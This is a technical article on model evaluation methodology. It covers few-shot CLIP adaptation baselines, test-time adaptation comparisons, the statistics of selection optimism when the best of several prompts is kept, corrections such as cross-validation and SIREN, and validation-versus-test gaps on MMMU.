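Silva-Rodríguez, Hajimiri and colleagues (2023) were stricter in *A Closer Look at the Few-Shot Adaptation of Large Vision-Language Models* and gave no method any validation images. They wrote that researchers had apparently tuned the settings of earlier methods on the test set or on a separate validation set. When the team used the best settings for one dataset on another, accuracy fell by as much as 21 percent compared with a simple baseline.

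The baseline is a linear probe, which learns one vector per class from the labelled images. The usual version starts from random vectors, which is why CLIP did worse in 2021 with one or two labelled images per class than with none. Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues started from CLIP's text vectors instead, so the probe keeps the information in the class names. The table gives average accuracy over 11 datasets for the ResNet-50 version of CLIP, with the same settings for every dataset.

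| Method | 1 image per class | 16 images per class |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP without labelled images | 57.71% | 57.71% |
| Linear probe, random start | 30.42% | 67.54% |
| Tip-Adapter | 58.86% | 64.61% |
| Tip-Adapter, fine-tuned | 60.29% | 71.40% |
| Linear probe, started from text vectors | 61.28% | 74.37% |
| CLAP | 62.79% | 74.57% |

CLAP, the team's own method, adds a penalty for moving a class's vector away from its text vector, with a separate strength for each class. The strength is the average probability that zero-shot CLIP gives to the correct class on that class's training images. The better CLIP already recognises beagles, the closer the "beagle" vector stays to its text vector and the less influence the labelled images have. This calculation replaces a setting that would otherwise need validation labels.

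CLAP scored 1.5 points higher than the plain probe with one image per class and 0.2 points higher with 16. Most of the improvement over Tip-Adapter therefore came from a better-built baseline, not from the new penalty.

The team had a stake in this comparison, and fixed settings may suit some methods better than others. The two probes also have settings, including a learning rate of 0.1, which the team chose so that the probes would fit the training images. Someone could make that choice without validation labels, although the table doesn't show whether other values would have done as well.

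Later results support the main conclusion. Li and colleagues reimplemented CLAP, and it beat the blend by 1.9 points on average, even when they chose the blend's λ using the test labels. LP++, another linear probe that needs no validation set, beat the blend by 1.5 points. With two images per class, CLAP scored 71.5 percent, compared with 69.3 percent for Tip-Adapter with both of its settings tuned on the test set.

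Labelled images used for validation could instead be used for training. Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues compared their probe, which used no validation set, with a cross-modal probe that used a small one, giving both the same total number of labelled images. With two images per class, their probe trained on both and scored 64.9 percent, while the cross-modal probe trained on one, kept the other for validation, and scored 64.1 percent. With 20 per class, the cross-modal probe kept four for validation and scored higher, at 76.0 percent compared with 75.0 percent.

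### Re-testing the test-time methods

Researchers have published many successors to TPT, often copying older methods' scores from earlier papers instead of rerunning the methods. The copied scores may come from a different version of CLIP or a different template. *The Illusion of Progress* (Sheng, Liang and colleagues, 2025) ran 15 test-time methods with the same models and the template "a photo of a [CLASS]" throughout its main tests.

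Some of the methods, such as TPT, adapt to each image separately. Others also use information from earlier test images. The table gives the average accuracy of CLIP alone and of four of the methods, all using CLIP's ResNet-50 version.

| Method | Uses earlier test images | Ten specialised datasets | ImageNet and four variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP alone | – | 55.84% | 44.19% |
| TPT | No | 57.80% | 47.21% |
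| ZERO | No | 55.76% | 47.47% |
| BoostAdapter | Yes | 58.60% | 48.07% |
| ECALP | Yes | 59.38% | 46.06% |

TPT kept its gains of two to three points. None of the newer methods that adapt to one image at a time beat it on the specialised datasets, and the best of them was ahead by less than 0.3 points on ImageNet and its variants. ECALP gained 3.5 points over CLIP on the specialised datasets, but it needs a stream of images from the same task, which a user with a single photo doesn't have.

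Sheng and colleagues compared the methods under the same conditions but did not equalise the tuning, although Li and colleagues describe the comparison that way. They ran each method with the settings its developers recommended, so if some developers had tuned more heavily on the same datasets, their methods kept that advantage. Sheng and colleagues also call the choice of settings at test time "an open and challenging problem".

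Recommended settings can also put a method at a disadvantage, especially with a model its developers never tried. On SigLIP, a contrastive model trained with a different objective, TPT raised average accuracy on the specialised datasets from 73.89 to 74.12 percent. The other six methods in that test lowered it, one by five points. Most of them still helped on ImageNet and its variants, where ZERO raised the average from 69.01 to 73.47 percent.

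The choice of template also changes how useful these methods look. On a dataset of textures, replacing the single template with several raised CLIP's accuracy by 0.94 points and ZERO's by 3.1 points. Some methods that use earlier test images did worse with several templates, even though the same templates helped CLIP on its own.

The methods also made CLIP overconfident, as expected from the entropy example. Sheng and colleagues measured calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. On the specialised datasets, this error was 5.7 points for CLIP alone and 11.3 with TPT. ECALP, the most accurate method on those datasets, had the largest error, at 32.2 points.

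## How much optimism comes from keeping the best of several prompts

An evaluator who tries ten prompts and reports the highest score will nearly always report a score above the average of the ten. Some of the difference is luck, because the winning prompt happened to suit the questions used to choose it. This part is called selection optimism, and it equals the winning prompt's score on those questions minus its expected score on new ones.

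The rest of the difference is real, since some prompts work better than others on any set of questions. It is the gap in true accuracy between the best prompt and a typical one, where true accuracy means the accuracy a prompt would have on an unlimited supply of similar questions.

Suppose a typical prompt has a true accuracy of 55 percent, and the best prompt has a true accuracy of 58 percent but scores 59 percent on the validation split. The validation score is optimistic by one point, since the best prompt should score about 58 percent on fresh questions. People who use a typical prompt should expect 55 percent, three points below the best prompt's true accuracy.

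### Prompts of equal quality

The optimism is easiest to calculate when all M prompts have the same true accuracy p, so that any difference between their scores is due to chance. A prompt's score on k questions depends on which questions are in the set, and its standard error is √(p(1−p)/k). For p = 0.55 and the 900 questions in MMMU's validation split, the standard error is 1.66 percentage points.

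If the scores of M prompts varied independently, the highest would on average be c(M) standard errors above p, where c(M) is the expected maximum of M draws from a standard normal distribution. For ten prompts, c(M) is 1.54, so the optimism would be about 2.6 points.

But the scores are not independent, because every prompt faces the same questions. If the validation questions happen to be easy, all the scores rise together, which doesn't favour one prompt over another. The score of prompt i therefore has a shared part and a part of its own:

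score(i) = p + √(p(1−p)/k) × [√ρ × S + √(1−ρ) × E(i)]

S is the luck that all the prompts share and E(i) is the luck of prompt i alone. Both follow the standard normal distribution, and ρ is the correlation between any two prompts' scores. The winner is the prompt with the largest E(i), which averages c(M), while S averages zero. This gives:

selection optimism ≈ c(M) × √(p(1−p)/k) × √(1−ρ)

The table applies the formula to 900 questions and a true accuracy of 55 percent. The last row uses 61 prompts, the number in *Promptception*.

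| Prompts tried | c(M) | Optimism if independent | Optimism if ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.9 points | 0.4 points |
| 4 | 1.03 | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.6 | 1.1 |
| 61 | 2.33 | 3.9 | 1.7 |

Trying six times as many prompts raises the optimism by only 50%. The number of questions matters more. With 100 questions instead of 900, every figure in the last two columns would be three times as large.

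Evaluators can estimate the effect of the correlation from their saved replies. Let d be the share of questions that exactly one of two prompts gets right. For equally accurate prompts, d = 2p(1−p)(1−ρ), so the optimism is about c(M) × √(d/(2k)). At a correlation of 0.8, two prompts differ on about 10 percent of the questions. Independent prompts would differ on about half, which is unlikely for rewordings of one instruction.

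A common shortcut replaces c(M) with √(2 log M), using the natural logarithm, so the optimism is about σ√(2 log M/k), where σ is √(p(1−p)). Li and Long (2026), in *The Price of Choosing Examples*, use this approximation to introduce "context overfitting", the tendency of a chosen prompt to look better on the examples used to choose it. For 900 questions, the shortcut gives 3.6 points for ten independent prompts and 4.8 for 61, compared with 2.6 and 3.9 from c(M). Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, note that the shortcut is accurate only when M is large. For four prompts, √(2 log M) is 1.67, while the correct value is 1.03.

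### Prompts that really differ

Real differences between prompts reduce the optimism, because a prompt that is clearly better doesn't need luck to win. Hu and Tang's model covers this case. Let s be the standard deviation of the prompts' true accuracies, and let e be the standard error of each prompt's own luck, √(p(1−p)/k) × √(1−ρ). If both follow normal distributions, then:

selection optimism ≈ c(M) × e² ÷ √(s² + e²)

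real advantage of the chosen prompt over the average ≈ c(M) × s² ÷ √(s² + e²)

When s is 0, the first formula reduces to the one for equal prompts. The table shows both results for ten prompts, 900 questions and ρ = 0.8, which gives e = 0.74 points.

| Spread of true accuracies (s) | Selection optimism | Real advantage over the average prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 1.1 points | 0 points |
| 1 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
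| 2 | 0.4 | 2.9 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 7.6 |

With a validation split as large as MMMU's, a gap of several points in accuracy between the best prompt and a typical one is a bigger concern than the optimism from reporting the best prompt's score. That optimism is largest when the prompts are equally good, in which case the choice of prompt makes no difference to the model's users.

These formulas can be applied to *Promptception*'s results on MMMU-Pro, which has 1,730 questions. GPT-4o's best prompt out of 59 scored 10.2 points above its trimmed mean. If the prompts were equally good and independent, luck would produce a lead of about 2.7 points, so most of GPT-4o's gap must come from real differences between prompts. LLaVA-OneVision's best prompt led its trimmed mean by 1.2 points, which could be entirely luck, because 59 equally good prompts with a correlation of 0.8 would produce the same lead.

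### Finding the best prompt with few labels

Most of the direct evidence on prompt selection comes from text-only models. The same statistical reasoning applies when a question includes an image, but the spread of accuracy across prompts and the correlation between prompts' results could be different.

Perez, Kiela and Cho raised this problem in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* (2021), after GPT-3 had made few-shot prompts popular. Researchers said their models learned from a handful of examples, but they used many more to choose the prompts. Perez and colleagues called this "tuned few-shot learning", and used "true few-shot learning" for tests where the handful of examples is the only labelled data available. They argued that researchers should compare tuned methods with ordinary supervised learning on the same total amount of data, including the validation examples.

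They then tested how well researchers could choose a prompt with only five labelled examples. The nine models ranged from a small version of GPT-2 to the largest GPT-3. They had to complete statements of 41 kinds of fact, such as a person's birthplace, with about 12 candidate prompts for each kind. One selection method was cross-validation, which puts four examples in the prompt, measures the probability the model gives to the correct answer for the fifth, and repeats this with each example left out in turn.

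The chosen prompts were 5 to 7 points less accurate than the best ones, and closed only 20 to 40 percent of the gap between the average prompt and the best. For most model sizes, the prompt chosen by cross-validation beat a randomly chosen one only about 56 percent of the time. With the largest GPT-3, cross-validation found the best prompt in 21 percent of cases, compared with 9 percent by chance.

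The true gap may be somewhat smaller. Perez and colleagues measured accuracy for each kind of fact on about 120 questions. If they also used those questions to identify the best prompt, that selection somewhat inflated its score. Even so, five labelled examples were seldom enough to find the best prompt.

Even 200 labelled questions are often too few to identify a single best prompt. In *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation*, Du, Liang and colleagues (2026) wrote 20 prompts for MMLU and 20 for GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems. They tested three small open models on five random sets each of 50, 100 and 200 questions. Each run used the same questions for all 20 prompts, and the models answered without random sampling. The table shows the results with 200 questions. The correlation is the average agreement between two runs' rankings, where 1 means the same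 order.

| Model | Task | Rank correlation | Different winners in five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | GSM8K | 0.88 | 3 |
| Mistral-7B | MMLU | 0.60 | 5 |
| Phi-3-mini | GSM8K | 0.91 | 3 |
| Phi-3-mini | MMLU | 0.82 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GSM8K | 0.67 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MMLU | 0.86 | 4 |

Du and colleagues write that rankings were more stable on MMLU than on GSM8K, but their figures show this only for Qwen. There is firmer evidence that the top-ranked prompt changed often, even when the rankings as a whole agreed closely. The bad prompts stayed near the bottom, while first place shifted among several good ones.

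Such changes matter little to someone who just wants a good prompt, since any of the top prompts with nearly equal scores will do. They matter more for a published score, because the highest of several nearly equal scores is likely to be inflated by chance.

### Measuring the optimism

Li and Long measured selection optimism on Banking77, which asks a model to sort bank customers' messages into 77 categories. They combined four instructions, four rules for picking solved examples and four layouts into 64 prompt recipes. In each trial, they drew 2 to 64 recipes and 16 to 256 validation questions, picked the recipe with the fewest errors, and compared its score on those questions with its accuracy on 1,024 other questions (512 for GPT-4.1-mini). They ran 12,000 trials for each of two models.

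With 64 recipes and 64 questions, the winner's score was too high by an average of 2.3 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 2.8 points for GPT-4.1-mini. Li and Long's theoretical upper limit for this case is 18 points. The difference for Qwen breaks down as follows:

- The limit uses √(2 log M). Replacing this with c(64), which is about 2.34, lowers it to 14.6 points.
- The limit also assumes an error rate of 50 percent, where scores vary most. The average recipe had an error rate of 19.2 percent, which brings the figure down to 11.5 points.
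- The remaining drop, from 11.5 to 2.3 points, comes from correlation between the recipes and from real differences in quality. The recipes' error rates ranged from 9.2 to 36.6 percent.

Across all the combinations, average optimism rose roughly in line with √(log M/k), as the theory predicts, but only about a fifth as steeply as the limit. The trials all drew on one pool of 256 validation questions, so they are less varied than the same number of trials with separately drawn questions would be.

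Evaluators often improve a prompt in stages instead of picking one from a list. Li and Long imitated this by choosing the instruction, then the rule for picking examples, then the layout, all on the same 64 questions. For Qwen, the optimism was 0.4 points after the first choice, 0.5 after the second and 1.5 after the third. For GPT-4.1-mini, it was 1.1, 1.1 and 1.9 points. When an evaluator revises a prompt several times, the final comparison therefore understates how much they have used the validation questions.

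Hu and Tang studied automatic systems that rewrite their own prompts. The system gave a model its current instruction and some of its mistakes, and the model wrote four new versions. The system scored these on a fixed set of questions and kept the best one if it beat the current instruction. The researchers also tested the instructions on 600 held-out questions. They used Qwen2.5 models on Banking77, GSM8K and TREC, a task in which the model identifies what type of answer a question calls for.

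They predicted how much the measured gains would overstate the real ones, using the noise in the scores and a separate pilot study of how good the rewrites usually were. The table compares these predictions with the results for the 72 changes that systems accepted in the first round, when no earlier choice had been based on the questions.

| Selection questions | Observed overstatement | Predicted overstatement |
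|---|---|---|
| 16 | 9.1 points | 9.0 points |
| 64 | 3.2 | 3.8 |
| 256 | 0.1 | 1.3 |

The predictions match the averages well, but not the individual settings. With 16 questions, one model's gain was too high by 1.9 points on TREC, where the prediction was 5.9, and by 12.9 points on Banking77, where the prediction was 7.0. Each of these figures comes from only four to six accepted changes.

The systems kept reusing the same questions, and their final scores were 13 to 20 points too high with 16 questions and 1 to 5 points too high with 256. The measured gains were less inflated for later changes than for the first ones. A likely reason is that the current instruction had been selected partly by luck, so a new version had to beat an inflated score.

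The same thing happened when Hu and Tang ran GEPA, a well-known program that improves prompts automatically, with 16 validation questions and a newer Qwen model.

| Task | Gain on the 16 validation questions | Gain on 600 held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| TREC | 38.8 points | 19.2 points |
| Banking77 | 18.8 | 1.2 |
| GSM8K | 6.2 | −0.9 |

With 256 validation questions, the two gains differed by at most 3 points, partly because GEPA had time to find only three candidate prompts. When it ran for longer, the overstatement was still much smaller than with 16 questions. The gains in GEPA's own paper come from separate test sets, so these results don't cast doubt on them. But someone who reports the validation score from such a program could claim an improvement that doesn't exist. On Banking77, for example, validation scores from another optimiser, MIPROv2, implied a gain of about 5 points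 for prompts that were 1.6 points worse than the original.

Prompts can be chosen on sets not much larger than 16 questions. For example, an evaluator who picked a different prompt for each of MMMU's 30 subjects would have only 30 validation questions for each choice. With ten equally good prompts, a true accuracy of 55 percent and a correlation of 0.8, the average optimism would be about 6 points.

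### Scoring the winner on fresh questions

The simplest remedy is to report the chosen prompt's score on a separate test set, with its standard error. The evaluator must first fix every other setting, including the parsing rules. According to Li and Long, this score needs no correction for selection, however many prompts the evaluator tried. That no longer holds if the evaluator revises the prompt after seeing the test score.

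On MMMU's 10,500 test questions, the standard error for a model near 55 percent is about 0.5 points. The score still measures accuracy with the chosen prompt, so it includes any real advantage that prompt has over a typical one. It also doesn't show how the prompt would do on another benchmark, where such an advantage often disappears, as Rosenthal and colleagues found for layouts.

A small test set removes the average error but leaves much uncertainty. Hu and Tang scored the original and final instructions on 64 new questions, which took about a tenth as many evaluations as the search. The reported gain was then right on average, and its typical error fell from 15.5 to 5.7 points, which is still as large as many of the gains. They estimated that detecting an improvement of a few points would take a few hundred questions.

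The same trade-off arises if an evaluator has only MMMU's 900 validation questions and sets 300 aside for testing. The standard error on 300 questions is 2.9 points. For ten prompts with a correlation of 0.8, testing on separate questions removes only about one point of optimism, so the score on those 300 could easily be further from the truth than the best prompt's score on all 900.

### Using every question for both purposes

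Cross-validation makes better use of a limited set. With 900 questions, it works like this:

1. Divide the questions at random into five parts of 180.
2. Set one part aside and choose the best prompt on the other 720 questions.
3. Score that prompt on the 180 questions that played no part in the choice.
4. Repeat with each of the other parts set aside, and average the five scores.

Every question contributes to the final score, but never to the score of a prompt it helped to choose. The five rounds may pick different prompts, so the average describes the selection method rather than any single prompt. If the search needs its own split into development and validation questions, that split must be made within the 720. This is nested cross-validation, and it can take a lot of compute because the whole search runs again in every round.

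An evaluator can also split the questions in half at random, choose on one half, test on the other, and repeat this many times. SIREN, a method from May 2026, is a version of this with confidence intervals. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, designed it for prompts found by automatic search. It has five steps:

1. Finish the search and freeze a shortlist of prompts.
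2. Take a separate pool of questions and split it at random into a scoring half and a held-out half.
3. Give each prompt a weight based on its accuracy on the scoring half, with more weight for higher accuracy.
4. Calculate the weighted average of the prompts' accuracies on the held-out half.
5. Repeat with ten random splits, average the results, and calculate a confidence interval by randomly reweighting the questions many times.

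The weights make SIREN's estimate steadier than one based on a single winner per split, because a tiny change in the scores can't switch the whole result from one prompt to another. They also change what is being estimated, which becomes the expected accuracy of a prompt drawn at random from the shortlist, with the weights as probabilities.

Zhang and colleagues tested SIREN on the mathematics and law questions of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. They ran 176 combinations of the two subjects, 11 open models, two search methods and four search budgets. For each pairing of subject and search method, the winner's score on the full pool was on average 1.0 to 3.1 points above a reference value for SIREN's weighted rule. SIREN's own estimates were within 0.2 points of that reference value.

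These results make the winner's score look more inflated than it was. The weights are proportional to exp(accuracy), with accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1. Two prompts that score 35 and 25 percent get weights of 52.5 and 47.5 percent, so the reference is close to a plain average of the shortlist. Much of the 1.0 to 3.1 points could be the best prompt's real advantage over that average.

The team's own reanalysis supports this reading. It compared each method's result with the quantity the method was meant to report. For the winner's score, that was the accuracy to expect from picking the winner on a fresh set of questions. The table gives the average size of the error over all 176 combinations.

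| Method | Error against SIREN's reference | Error against the method's own target |
|---|---|---|
| Winner on all questions | 1.85 points | 0.22 points |
| Winner from one split | 1.67 | 1.28 |
| Winners from repeated splits, averaged | 1.30 | 0.56 |
| SIREN | 0.24 | 0.24 |

The choice of target also affected how often the winner's score and SIREN were right about whether tuning had beaten the default prompt. The winner's score was right in 109 of the 176 cases when judged against SIREN's reference, and SIREN was right in 167. Each was right in 165 cases when judged against its own target.

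The 0.22-point estimate probably understates the optimism. Zhang and colleagues simulated fresh data by resampling the same questions and treated each prompt's score on the full pool as its true accuracy. They therefore counted any chance gain in the winning prompt's score on that pool as part of its true accuracy.

In a simulation with 50 equally good prompts and 500 questions, the highest score was 4.3 points above the true accuracy on average. An ordinary 95 percent confidence interval around that score contained the true accuracy only 49 percent of the time. Intervals centred on SIREN's estimate contained it about 95 percent of the time.

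The team also compared SIREN with nested cross-validation for one model on the law questions, running the whole search 20 times. SIREN's estimate averaged 32.7 percent, while the same weighted rule scored 32.0 percent on the outer test questions. The single prompts that the searches returned scored 32.4 percent. The methods roughly agree here, although the comparison covers only one model and one subject. SIREN suits people who want to evaluate a search method by running the search once. An evaluator who has already chosen a prompt needs that prompt's own accuracy, which a separate test set measures directly.

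### Estimating the luck from saved answers

Evaluators who have no spare questions can still check whether a winner's lead is larger than chance would produce. Marchenko and Somov (2026), in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, did this by resampling the test questions:

1. Draw a new set of questions at random from the test set, allowing repeats, and use the same set for every prompt.
2. Calculate how much each prompt gains over the original prompt on the new set.
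3. Subtract the gain that the prompt had on the real test set, so that each prompt's gain now varies around zero.
4. Record the largest of these adjusted gains.
5. Repeat thousands of times and average the results.

The average is the expected gain from picking the best prompt if none is truly better than the original. Every prompt is scored on the same resampled questions, so the method preserves the correlation between their scores without requiring an estimate of ρ.

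CivilComments is a set of online comments that models classify as toxic or not, grouped here by the identities they mention. Performance was measured by balanced accuracy, which gives toxic and harmless comments equal weight. The best of 36 prompts raised this accuracy for the worst-scoring group by 1.9 points, less than the 2.7 points that chance alone would have given. On MultiNLI, a test of whether one sentence contradicts another, the best prompt's gain exceeded chance.

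Looking only at the worst group adds a second selection to the choice of the best prompt. Across three datasets, the gain expected from chance was about three times as large for the worst group as for the whole test set. Chance could likewise explain some of the gain when a new prompt seems to fix a model's weakest MMMU subject.

Hu and Tang corrected the winner's score itself. In their model, the real share of the winner's lead over the average prompt is s² ÷ (s² + e²). With a spread (s) of 2 points and the e of 0.74 points from the earlier table, this is 88 percent, so a lead of 3.3 points shrinks to 2.9. In one of their tests with 16 questions, the winners' measured leads were 5.0 points too high on average, and shrinking them reduced that error to 0.6 points. The correction adjusts the differences between prompts, so it can't remove an error they all share, such as one caused by an easy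 set of questions.

Li and Long give a lower bound on the winning prompt's true accuracy that is guaranteed to hold at least 95 percent of the time. To compute it, an evaluator subtracts √((log M + log 20)/2k) from that prompt's score. The bound held in all 24,000 of their trials, but it is very cautious. For ten prompts and 900 questions, the evaluator would subtract 5.4 points, about five times the optimism expected with a correlation of 0.8.

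M must include every prompt the evaluator compared on those questions. If someone tries 64 prompts, keeps only the best one and sets M to 1, the correction will be too small. In a simulation of this mistake, the supposed 95 percent guarantee held only 57 percent of the time.

### Choosing more cautiously

Another approach changes which prompt the evaluator picks. Du and colleagues scored each prompt on several random sets of questions and ranked the prompts by a lower confidence bound:

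lower bound = average score − z × (standard deviation of the scores ÷ √number of sets)

They set z to 1, so a prompt's lower bound is its average accuracy minus one standard error. Suppose that prompt A averages 62 percent with a standard error of 3 points, and prompt B averages 61 percent with a standard error of 1 point. Their lower bounds are 59 and 60 percent, so the evaluator picks B. The rule penalises prompts that do well on some sets and badly on others.

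To test the cautious rule, Du and colleagues used it to choose a prompt on four of their five question sets and scored that prompt on the fifth, then repeated this with each set left out. They compared the results with those from picking the prompt with the highest average score. Over 18 combinations of model, task and number of questions, the cautious rule did better in six, the same in eight and worse in four. The largest gain was 8.4 points, for Qwen on GSM8K with 50 questions, and the largest loss was 2.4 points, for Mistral on MMLU with 100.

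Du and colleagues write that on GSM8K the rule consistently matched or beat the highest average, but it did worse in two of the nine GSM8K cases, and three of its six wins were by half a point or less. Each combination had only five test sets, and scores often varied by several points between them, so the evidence is too weak to show that the rule helps in general. Even when the rule picks a better prompt, the score on the selection questions is optimistic, so the evaluator still needs fresh questions or a correction.

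## Validation scores and test scores compared on MMMU

The 2024 version of the MMMU paper reports validation and test scores for 33 vision-language models. If developers had tuned their models or prompts to the validation questions, the models should have done worse on the test questions, whose answers were still secret. LLaVA-1.6-34B, an open model, scored 51.1 percent on validation and 44.7 percent on test. GPT-4V scored 56.8 and 55.7 percent.

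LLaVA's drop of 6.4 points looks like evidence of tuning, but about half of it comes from a difference in subjects.

### Correcting for the mix of subjects

The validation split has 30 questions for each of MMMU's 30 subjects. The test split has 603 questions on chemistry but only 112 on literature. LLaVA-1.6 got 29.5 percent of the chemistry questions right and 91.1 percent of the literature questions. Chemistry therefore counts more than five times as much as literature towards the model's test score, but the two subjects count equally towards its validation score.

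To compare the splits fairly, the test score should also give every subject equal weight:

corrected test score = (accuracy in subject 1 + … + accuracy in subject 30) ÷ 30

This raises LLaVA's test score from 44.7 to 47.9 percent and cuts the gap between its validation and test scores to 3.2 points. GPT-4V's test score rises to 58.1 percent, slightly above its validation score.

A quicker correction weights MMMU's six discipline scores by their number of subjects: four for Art & Design, four for Humanities & Social Science, seven for Tech & Engineering and five for each of the others. This gives LLaVA a score of 46.8 percent and leaves a gap of 4.3 points. That gap is too large because the number of test questions also varies between subjects within a discipline. In Art & Design, LLaVA scored 80.5 percent on design and 32.6 percent on music, and the test split has about twice as many music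 questions as design questions.

The table covers two groups of models from the paper's main table: the seven whose developers supplied both scores, and the five highest-scoring vision-language models among those the MMMU team ran itself. The last two columns are not in the paper; they are calculated from the subject scores that Yue and colleagues published.

| Model | Results from | Validation | Test | Corrected test | Gap |
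|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SenseChat-Vision | Developer | 54.6% | 50.3% | 53.0% | 1.6 |
| VILA1.5 | Developer | 51.9% | 46.9% | 49.9% | 2.0 |
| InternVL-Chat-V1.2 | Developer | 51.6% | 46.2% | 49.1% | 2.5 |
| Qwen-VL-MAX | Developer | 51.4% | 46.8% | 49.8% | 1.6 |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | Developer | 51.1% | 44.7% | 47.9% | 3.2 |
| Yi-VL-34B | Developer | 45.9% | 41.6% | 44.6% | 1.3 |
| InternLM-XComposer2 | Developer | 43.0% | 38.2% | 41.2% | 1.8 |
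| GPT-4V | MMMU team | 56.8% | 55.7% | 58.1% | −1.3 |
| Qwen-VL-7B | MMMU team | 35.9% | 32.9% | 35.1% | 0.8 |
| InstructBLIP | MMMU team | 35.7% | 33.8% | 35.7% | 0.0 |
| BLIP-2 | MMMU team | 35.4% | 34.0% | 36.1% | −0.7 |
| CogVLM | MMMU team | 32.1% | 30.1% | 31.6% | 0.5 |

All seven models with developer-supplied results scored higher on validation than on test, by 1.3 to 3.2 points. The gaps for the other five models are small and go in both directions. One possible explanation is that developers tuned to the validation split.

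Results for the other 21 models weaken that conclusion. Developers also supplied the results for 12 of them, and those gaps range from −2.7 to 2.8 points, with an average of 0.1. Over all 33 models, the average gap is 0.8 points for developer-supplied results and 0.3 for the MMMU team's own. The models in the two groups also differ in strength. GPT-4V is the only model the MMMU team ran that scored above 40 percent on validation, so few of the team's results are comparable to the strongest developer-supplied ones.

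### What could explain the remaining gaps

Chance could explain most of the gaps between validation and test scores. The standard error of a validation score near 50 percent is about 1.7 points, and the largest of the 33 gaps, LLaVA's 3.2 points, is just under two standard errors. Even MMMU's random-guessing baseline, which can't be tuned, has a gap of −1.6 points after the correction.

Every model answered the same 900 validation questions, so the seven gaps in the table are not independent evidence. Four of the models (LLaVA-1.6, Yi-VL-34B, InternVL-Chat-V1.2 and VILA1.5) were reportedly built on the same language model, Yi-34B. In Tech & Engineering, all four scored 5 to 8 points higher on validation than on test, while GPT-4V and Qwen-VL-MAX scored lower on validation. If the validation questions in those subjects happened to suit Yi-34B, all four gaps would be larger.

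Easier validation questions should raise nearly every model's score, but the average gap over all 33 models is only 0.6 points, so the validation split can't have been much easier for models of that period. The paper's difficulty labels don't show whether it was easier, because one of the published figures is probably wrong. By those labels, 27 percent of all MMMU questions are hard but only 25 percent of the test questions are, which implies that about 46 percent of the validation and development questions are hard. With that many hard questions, GPT-4V should have scored about 50 percent on validation, judging by its test accuracy at each level of difficulty, but it scored 56.8 percent.

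Choosing prompts on the validation split would also raise validation scores above test scores. By the earlier estimate, picking the best of ten similar prompts adds about one point at most. The MMMU team chose prompts this way for models without a default, and there is little sign of inflation in its results. Developers may have made more choices, for example by comparing dozens of checkpoints (versions of a model saved at different stages of training). Checkpoints probably differ more in their answers than rewordings of one prompt do, so luck can raise the best validation score by more.

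Training data could also explain why a model scores higher on validation than on test. The validation answers were public and the test answers were not, so a model trained on MMMU questions with their answers would gain only on validation. Developers could also have picked training data because it raised the validation score, even if it included no MMMU questions.

The results table is not enough to distinguish these explanations, because each predicts a higher score on validation than on test. The table doesn't record how many prompts or checkpoints a developer tried, or what data the model was trained on.

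Now that both sets of answers are public, an evaluator could isolate the effect of choosing a prompt by running the same ten prompts on both splits. Harder test questions should lower all ten scores by a similar amount. If the prompt that scored highest on validation drops more than the average prompt, the extra drop is an estimate of selection optimism. The estimate would be noisy for a single model, so the evaluator would need to average it over many models.

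*Towards Annotation-Free Validation of MLLMs* tested three newer models for logical consistency, which requires no answer key. Of these, Gemma-3-12B scored 12.2 percent on MMMU's validation split and 10.8 percent on test, while InternVL-3.5-8B scored 34.0 percent on validation and 37.6 percent on test. A model that had memorised validation answers might answer those questions more consistently, but InternVL was less consistent on them than on the test questions. However, consistency is not the same as accuracy, and these are too few models to conclude much about others.

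### How repeated use wears out a public split

When a team keeps a change because it raised the MMMU validation score, some of the gain is luck specific to those 900 questions, and it carries over into the next version. Suppose one team tries ten mixtures of training data and publishes the one that scores best on validation. A second team adopts that mixture and tries ten prompts. The second team compares only ten options, but its final score also includes luck from the first team's choice. After years of this, nobody knows how many options researchers have compared on the same questions, so nobody can calculate how much these choices have inflated validation scores.

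MMMU's public questions have been used heavily. Stanford AIMS Lab's *MMMU_DEV_VAL* contains answers from 253 test-takers, apparently all models, to the same 1,050 validation and development questions.

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), which applies ideas from the theory of psychological testing to machine learning, explains that a score on a sample of questions can be generalized to other questions only if the model and the sample are independent. Repeated tuning on the same questions breaks that independence, even if no model ever trains on them.

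It is less clear how much damage this does in practice. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) notes that theory predicts measurable overfitting when researchers reuse a test set for a long time. But in the best-known check, in 2019, Recht and colleagues built a new test set for ImageNet by following the original procedure, and *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?* (2026) describes the model rankings on it as largely unchanged and reports little sign that models had been fitted to the old set. Accuracy reportedly fell by more than ten points, but it fell for nearly all the models, which suggests that the new images were harder.

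Part of the reason ImageNet scores have held up despite reuse of the validation set may be that models tend to get the same images wrong. This leaves less room for one to score higher by luck, and the same is true of similar prompts. ImageNet also has 50,000 validation images, while MMMU has only 900 validation questions, so the standard error on MMMU is about seven times as large at the same accuracy. ImageNet's results are therefore only weak evidence that MMMU scores will hold up under reuse.

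### What hidden answers prevent

When test answers are withheld, evaluators can't quickly score dozens of prompts on the test questions and keep the best, and developers can't accidentally train on the answers. If a server scores the predictions, its operators can limit the number of submissions. Each returned score still gives some information about the answers, so allowing many submissions weakens the protection.

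Withholding test answers also has a drawback. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* points out that researchers who can't mark the test questions themselves often tune and report on the labelled split, as they have with ImageNet's validation images and the development split of GLUE, a set of language tasks. The hidden test split isn't used for tuning, but the published scores come from data that was.

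Other benchmarks protect their test questions in different ways. The planned *Ongiini-Eval-OW Benchmark* (2026), for translation into two Namibian languages, will publish all 600 items and ask developers not to look at 180 of them while building their systems. *NitiBench+* (2026), a test of Thai law, publishes 498 validation cases but keeps all 500 test cases private, including the questions. Its developers run every model on the leaderboard themselves and keep another 672 cases in reserve. According to the paper, private test sets or held-out answers account for 60 percent of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a widely quoted ranking of AI models.

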